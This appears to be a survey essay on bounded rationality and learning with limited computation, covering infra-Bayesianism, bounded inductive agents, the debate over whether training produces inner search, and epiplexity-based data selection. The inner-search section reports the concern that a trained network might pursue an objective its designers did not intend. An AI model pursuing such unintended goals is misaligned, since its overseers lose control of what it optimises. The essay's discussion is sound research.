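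Much of the programme's published work concerns a different consequence of limited computation. If an agent can consider only tractable hypotheses, usually none of them is exactly true, especially when its world contains other agents as complicated as itself. Infra-Bayesianism, developed by Kosoy and Alexander Appel, lets a hypothesis describe only part of the world. The agent keeps a set of probability distributions and prepares for the worst one. In *A mostly critical review of infra-Bayesianism* (2023), David Matolcsi examined the theory's progress on the problems it was meant to solve and criticised its extension to physics in particular. Kosoy's programme is wider than infra-Bayesianism, so this criticism does not affect the case for a frugal prior. However, progress on infra-Bayesianism doesn't help produce a frugal prior unless someone also finds a tractable language for infra-Bayesian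 hypotheses.

### Learning which advice to trust

A more modest theory leaves out planning ahead and requires only that an agent learn to make good individual decisions. Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, give the example of a choice between 0.6 dollars and a payment of either 0 or 1 dollars, set by the 10^100th binary digit of π. Under standard decision theory, the agent should calculate the digit. Since nobody can do that, a sensible agent values the digit at 0.5 and takes the 0.6 dollars.

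Their agent faces an endless series of such choices, with rewards between 0 and 1. Before each choice it estimates the reward it will get. It also has a list of hypotheses, each of which recommends an option and promises a reward. A boundedly rational inductive agent meets two conditions:

1. Its estimates are not too high on average in the long run. If e_t is its estimate and r_t the reward in round t, the average of e_t − r_t must end up at or below zero, apart from an error that vanishes.
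2. If a hypothesis promises more than the agent's estimate infinitely often, the agent must have good reason to ignore it. It has to test the hypothesis by following its advice, and the total of r_t − h_t over these tests, where h_t is the promised reward, must fall without limit.

One hypothesis in the example always recommends the certain payment and promises exactly 0.6. Since the payment always matches that promise, the agent may ignore the hypothesis only a finite number of times. After the last time it does so, the agent's estimates are at least 0.6, and by the first condition it must earn at least 0.6 on average. Unless the agent can predict the digits, it has to take the certain payment nearly every time.

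Oesterheld and colleagues build such an agent as an auction. Hypotheses bid for the right to decide, and none can bid more than the reward it predicts or the money it has. The winner pays its bid and receives the actual reward, so a hypothesis that overestimates its rewards runs out of money. Every hypothesis also gets a small allowance, so none is excluded forever.

If the hypotheses take time of order g(t) in round t, the auction takes time of order g(t) × q(t), where q must grow without limit but can do so as slowly as one likes. Oesterheld and colleagues proved that some extra time is unavoidable. If the agent took only time of order g(t), some hypothesis could calculate the agent's choice and, as in Legg's theorem about predictors, do the opposite, recommending a different option and promising a reward of 1. The agent could never test this recommendation because it would never follow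 it.

The theory also handles choices whose rewards depend on what the agent chooses. Suppose that option A always gives a reward of 0.5, while option B gives 1 if the agent's program chooses A, and 0 otherwise. An agent that knew all logical facts would know its own choice and would always prefer the other option. The bounded agent learns that it gets nothing whenever it chooses B, and settles on A. The theorem also shows that some pairs of bounded agents, though not necessarily all, learn to cooperate in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma.

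These guarantees hold only in the limit, which can be very far off. In Oesterheld and colleagues' example, hypothesis number i receives an allowance of 1/(n × i²) in round n. The tenth hypothesis would need about 3 × 10^21 rounds to accumulate enough for a bid of 0.5, unless it had already made a profit from lower bids. The agent also maximises only its immediate reward, so it would never repair the worn machine. Oesterheld and colleagues leave open whether their theory can help build better systems.

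Anyone can write down this theory's agent, which is an advantage over bounded optimality, where the designer must search for the best program. The agent needs only slightly more time than its hypotheses take, but the theory doesn't specify which hypotheses are worth including. A frugal prior is meant to determine that.

### Does training produce search?

A network trained to act well might contain a planner of its own that compares possible actions. In *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019), Evan Hubinger and colleagues argued that training tends to favour this because it tends to favour compact solutions. A program that searches for good actions can be short, whereas a policy for a complicated task may be very long. They worried that a network that searches might pursue an objective its designers didn't intend.

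Vendrov (2022), in *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search*, replies that this argument is based on a program's length and leaves out its running time. The shortest sorting program may be one that shuffles a list at random until it is in order, which takes 3.6 million shuffles on average for ten items. A network has a fixed amount of computation for each answer, and Vendrov imagines one with 50 steps in sequence, 100 million multiplications per step and 100 kilobytes of working memory. If predicting the consequences of an action takes ten of those steps, the network has time for only five rounds of prediction, each guided by the one before. It might do better to use all of its computation on rules of thumb.

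The two sides therefore start from different limits. Limited space for the program favours search, because a short procedure can replace a long list of instructions, while limited time counts against it. Modern networks have billions of parameters and little time per answer, which supports Vendrov's position. He accepts that evolution was different, since a genome is too small to specify a brain in detail, and that a network might learn to search in randomly generated mazes, which have few regularities to exploit.

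John Wentworth, another writer on AI safety, objects that Vendrov considers only the crudest kind of search. People planning a shopping trip look for a free hour, choose a shop near where they will be, and fill in the details later, rather than comparing thousands of complete plans. Wentworth counts any general method for turning goals into plans as search. Such a method can also call itself to solve parts of a problem. The same procedure can find a route from Los Angeles to Seattle and the shorter routes that make it up, so a network would have to store it only once.

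Vendrov and Wentworth disagree partly about what counts as search. Vendrov would not use the word for a program that solves a set of equations without trying any candidates, or for human problem solving, in which people consider only a few dozen possibilities. But they also disagree about training. Wentworth holds that compact solutions leave more parameters free to vary, so training has more ways to find them. Vendrov thinks that gradient descent favours functions with small weights, which need not have short descriptions. He asks what the short description of GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, is supposed to be.

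Later experiments have found some kind of planning inside networks. In 2024, Erik Jenner and colleagues studied the network of Leela Chess Zero, a chess program modelled on AlphaZero, without the usual search. In selected positions, they could read the best move two turns ahead from the network's internal values with 92% accuracy. Vendrov had tentatively expected AlphaZero's network not to search, because it is trained to imitate the results of a search.

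In 2025, Thomas Bush and colleagues examined a recurrent network that had learned Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets, without a built-in planner. They found plans for the boxes in its internal values, and altering a plan changed the network's moves to match. The network also played better when given extra time to compute before moving. Its method resembled a search forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets at the same time. These results are the strongest evidence against a general claim that gradient descent doesn't produce search. But Sokoban puzzles with random layouts are much like the mazes that Vendrov had listed as an exception, and this network repeats its layers several times before each move.

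Language models also seem to plan, at least over short distances. Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku's internal values represented candidate rhymes before the model began the second line of a couplet. Considering two or three rhymes is closer to Wentworth's idea of search than to Vendrov's.

Vendrov's argument also assumes a fixed budget, which a model that writes out its reasoning no longer has. Such a model can propose an approach, find a mistake and try another, for thousands of tokens. It can therefore search in the text it writes, even if the time limit prevents search within a single pass through the layers.

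## What a learner with limited computation can extract from data

A time limit affects what an agent can learn from data as well as what it can plan. Suppose a pseudorandom generator stretches a random 128-bit seed into a million bits. An observer with enough time to find the seed can predict the output fully, but if one-way functions exist, the output looks like coin tosses to an observer limited to efficient computation.

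Shannon entropy, the standard measure of information, describes only the first observer. An outcome with probability p carries log₂(1/p) bits of information, and entropy is the average of this quantity over all outcomes. A fair coin toss carries one bit. The generator has 2^128 equally likely seeds, so its output has at most 128 bits of entropy, however long it is.

Xu and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, proposed a measure that depends on the observer. They start from a set V of predictors that the observer is able to use. H_V(Y) is the lowest average number of bits that a predictor in V needs to record Y, and H_V(Y | X) is the lowest number after it has seen X. The usable information that X gives about Y is the difference:

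I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X).

If V contains every function, usable information is ordinary Shannon information. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) explains that if V contains only fast functions, encrypting a text can destroy its usable information and decrypting the text restores it. But the measure covers only how well an observer can predict, not how much the observer must learn to do so.

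### Epiplexity

*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) divides the information in a dataset into two parts. Epiplexity is the structure that an observer with limited computation can use, and time-bounded entropy is what remains unpredictable to that observer.

Let X be a random dataset of n bits, and let T(n) be the number of steps the observer may take. A program P qualifies if, within that limit, it can calculate the probability P(x) of any dataset x and can also generate datasets with those probabilities. Its length is |P| bits. A code based on P records x in about log₂(1/P(x)) bits, so the program and the data together take

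|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)]

bits, where E averages over the datasets that might occur. If P* is the qualifying program with the smallest total (the shorter one in a tie), then the epiplexity S and the time-bounded entropy H are

S_T(X) = |P*| and H_T(X) = E[log₂ 1/P*(X)].

Suppose that every dataset is a million bits long and that basic instructions take up about 100 bits of any program. In the third case below, a dataset has 50,000 records. Each record is ten random bits followed by the ten bits listed for them in a fixed table of 1,024 arbitrary rows.

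| Data | Epiplexity | Time-bounded entropy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Always a million ones | 100 | 0 |
| Output of the pseudorandom generator | 100 | 1,000,000 |
| Records that follow the table | 10,340 | 500,000 |

No fast program predicts the generator's output noticeably better than one that treats every bit as a coin toss, so a fast program can learn almost nothing from it. Storing the table takes 10,240 bits but saves half a million bits, because the table makes the second half of each record predictable.

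The total length is more stable than its division between program and data. A different program could start with an empty table and fill it in as it reads. Each row would still be encoded once, as part of the data, so the total would be almost the same, but the program would be only a few hundred bits long. A difference of a few bits in the instructions therefore determines whether the epiplexity is about 10,000 bits or a few hundred.

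### Reading epiplexity off a training run

Since nobody can search through all programs, Finzi and colleagues consider only neural networks. They estimate how much information it takes to reproduce a network's training. Counting the bits in its weights would be misleading, because a huge network that has seen ten examples has learned very little.

Their simpler estimate is

Σ (log₂ 1/P_i(Z_i) − log₂ 1/P_M(Z_i)),

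where Z_i is the i-th training example, P_i is the network just before it trains on that example and P_M is the final network. On a graph of the loss, this is the area between the curve and its final level. If the loss falls steadily from 8 bits per token to 4 over the first million tokens and then stays there, the estimate is two million bits. The loss never falls on noise, and it falls almost at once on trivial data, so the estimate is small for both.

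This method is only a rule of thumb, because it subtracts one upper limit from another and the result need not be an upper limit on anything. *Requential Coding* (Qiu, Finzi and colleagues, 2026) describes a rigorous alternative. A student network generates candidate training examples at random, and a teacher trained on real data selects which ones the student trains on. Anyone with the same starting network and random numbers can regenerate the candidates, so a list of the teacher's selections is enough to rebuild the student.

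The choices take few bits to specify when the two networks nearly agree. Suppose the student gives two possible next words a probability of 50% each, while the teacher gives them 90% and 10%. Recording one particular word using the student's probabilities takes one bit. Making the student draw a word with the teacher's probabilities takes about 0.53 bits per word, plus a small overhead for each batch. The number of bits per word falls to zero as the networks approach agreement.

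For each computing budget, Finzi and colleagues looked for the network size and amount of training that give the shortest total code. The budget covers both training the network and running it on the data. They found that the simpler estimate is usually several times larger than the rigorous one, but the two mostly rank datasets in the same order. The rigorous method takes two to ten times as long.

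Even the rigorous method guarantees an upper limit only on the sum of epiplexity and entropy, since the best possible program may divide the total differently. The estimate also holds only for a given family of networks and compute budget. Qiu and colleagues found that larger networks needed shorter codes to reach the same loss, even with up to a hundred times as many weights. Finzi and colleagues think the errors in these estimates are too small to change the ranking of datasets whose estimates differ widely, which is plausible but untested for networks other than transformers.

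### Can computation create information?

Finzi and colleagues use their definitions to resolve three apparent paradoxes. The first is that a fixed calculation seems unable to create information. It cannot raise the Shannon entropy of the data it is applied to, and it can raise the data's Kolmogorov complexity by at most about the length of its program. Yet AlphaZero learned superhuman chess from the rules alone, and its networks contain megabytes of what it learned.

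The classical results assume an observer with unlimited computation. For an observer with limited time, having a short program is very different from having the output it takes weeks to produce. Finzi and colleagues proved that, for observers limited to polynomial time, a pseudorandom generator raises the entropy from about the length of its seed to nearly the length of its output. This result assumes that one-way functions exist, and it covers only random information. They have no comparable theorem showing that computation creates structure.

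Experiments with cellular automata, which are rows of cells that change according to their neighbours, trained transformers to predict the state of 64 cells after 48 steps under three different rules. The networks learned Rule 15 quickly, so its data contained little entropy or epiplexity. They made no progress on Rule 30, whose data contained a lot of entropy and no epiplexity. On Rule 54 the loss kept falling slowly, and the data contained both. The three rules are equally short and take equally long to run, so neither the length of a program nor its running time shows how much a model can learn from its output.

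What a learner can extract from data also depends on what it already knows. *Financial Epiplexity* (2026), which applies epiplexity to markets, observes that simulated data can teach a risk model about financial crises, but that the data's epiplexity can collapse if the model has the simulator's code.

### Does the order of the data matter?

By Shannon's measure, two pieces of data contain the same total information in either order: H(X) + H(Y | X) = H(Y) + H(X | Y). But for an observer with limited computation, the order can matter. If two large primes come first, the observer can easily predict their product, but if the product comes first, the primes look random.

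Finzi and colleagues proved a general version for one-way permutations, which are one-way functions that give every n-bit input a different n-bit output. The total time-bounded entropy is higher when the output comes first than when the input does, and the difference eventually exceeds any fixed multiple of log n as n grows. The proof assumes that such permutations exist.

Another experiment tested the effect of data order using chess games from the website Lichess, with networks of up to 160 million weights and about five billion tokens of text. Some networks read the moves and then the final position, which is easy to work out from the moves. Others read the final position first and then predicted the moves that led to it. With enough computation, putting the final position first gave higher entropy and higher epiplexity.

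Networks also seemed to learn something useful from the harder order, which put the final position first and gave a higher training loss. After further training on 50,000 examples, networks with 10 million weights did about equally well on chess puzzles whichever order they had learned from, but those that had learned from the harder order were clearly better at judging which side was winning.

### Can a model learn more than its source contains?

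A model trained to predict data can learn to do more than imitate the process that generated the data, even though that process is the best possible predictor. Finzi and colleagues illustrate this with an example from Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI. A detective novelist can choose the murderer first and plant the clues afterwards. A reader who wants to predict the murderer's name has to reason from the clues, which the novelist never had to do.

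In one experiment, a network was given the starting state of a 32-cell automaton with up to five cells hidden, and had to predict the state four steps later. Hiding cells raised the measured epiplexity because the network had to infer the missing cells. The computation needed for the loss to settle grew exponentially with the number of hidden cells.

A short program can also be too slow to use. The blog post *From Entropy to Epiplexity (Interestingness Part 2)* gives an example from mathematics, where a few lines of code could list every provable theorem by testing all possible strings, but anyone with limited time does better with a large stock of reusable results. This kind of structure can disappear when more computation is available. On the cellular automaton Rule 54, run for 64 steps, networks that predicted the final state directly did best at small compute budgets, and they learned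 more structure as the budget grew. Above a certain budget, networks that wrote out intermediate states did better, and the measured structure (epiplexity) dropped abruptly, probably because these networks had learned to simulate the simple rule.

Finzi and colleagues suspect that the epiplexity of data can exceed the length of the program that generated it by any amount, but they have not proved it. They have proved, assuming one-way functions exist, that the epiplexity of some data grows at least as fast as log n, where n is the length of the data in bits. For a million bits, log₂ n is about 20, so the theorem guarantees far less structure than they measure in real data.

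The structure in their proof is also a secret key. A program that contains the key counts as a candidate for P*, although no efficient learner could find the key from examples. Finzi and colleagues criticise the measure of Xu and colleagues for leaving out the time it takes to find a good predictor, but their own formal definition also leaves out the time needed to find a program and limits only how long it may run. Their estimates avoid this problem because they come from trained networks.

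### Text, chess and images

Finzi and colleagues compared five billion tokens each of web text, chess games and small images. Text had the most epiplexity, which could help explain why training on text improves performance on so many other tasks. Images had the least, although they contained the most information overall. More than 99% of that information was random detail, such as the exact brightness of each pixel.

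However, the networks read each image as a list of grey values, one pixel at a time. Estimates based on published scaling laws suggest that grouping pixels into larger units considerably raises the epiplexity of images. The ranking therefore depends partly on how engineers prepare the data, although text also came first in these estimates, which assumed a trillion tokens.

Data can contain a lot of structure that is not useful. The table with 1,024 arbitrary rows has far more epiplexity than a string of ones, but learning it would help with nothing else. Finzi and colleagues acknowledge that epiplexity does not guarantee better performance on any particular task.

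### Choosing and generating training data

The resulting design principle is to prefer training sources, orderings and synthetic data from which the learner can extract the most structure. Engineers were already choosing and ordering data without this theory. Adaptive Data Optimization (ADO), a 2024 method, shifts training towards sources on which the loss is falling fast. Finzi and colleagues found that ADO had selected data with higher epiplexity, although it wasn't designed to, and that the resulting model did better on new tasks.

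Su, Potapczynski and colleagues (2026) tested the connection more directly in *Epiplexity Guided Data Selection and Generation for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*. They trained a separate network on each of the five largest sources in the Pile, a standard text collection, and measured each network's average accuracy on seven tasks. Accuracy rose with epiplexity (r = 0.88), but with only five data points, the result is of borderline statistical significance.

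A network trained only on the Pile's largest source, a collection of web pages, also beat one trained with ADO. The Pile is therefore a poor test of methods for selecting data. This weakens the earlier evidence from ADO, which also came from the Pile.

Su and colleagues then built EpiSelect, which uses epiplexity to choose data during training. It fits a curve to the falling loss on each source, predicts how much epiplexity another token from that source would add, and samples more often from the sources with the highest predictions. They tested it on a more balanced collection, the Common Pile, with 15 billion training tokens. The table gives average accuracy on ten tasks:

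| Method | 124 million weights | 1.3 billion weights |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No selection | 38.7% | 42.2% |
| ADO | 39.4% | 42.8% |
| EpiSelect | 39.5% | 43.3% |

EpiSelect only matches ADO on the smaller network and beats it by half a percentage point on the larger one. The theory did come before the design here, but the gain is small, and both networks are tiny by current standards. Su and colleagues have not proved that maximising the quantity EpiSelect uses leads to the highest true epiplexity. The follow-up shares authors with the original paper, so a test by an independent group would be valuable.

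Su and colleagues' second method, EpiGen, uses one copy of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, to generate training text for another copy. The first copy is rewarded when training on its latest text lowers the second copy's loss on everything the first has produced so far. This reward avoided the problems of two simpler ones. When the reward favoured text that was easy to predict, the first copy repeated itself constantly, and when it measured progress only on the latest batch, the text drifted towards noise.

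The benefit to the learner was less clear. After fine-tuning, it averaged 76.7 on GLUE, a set of language tests, compared with 73.9 for the original GPT-2. But a learner trained on text from an unchanged copy of GPT-2 scored 76.0, so most of the gain did not come from the epiplexity reward. Both learners became slightly worse at predicting real text. The method made essentially no difference when Su and colleagues started from random weights instead of GPT-2's. This suggests that the useful structure came from GPT-2's training on human writing.
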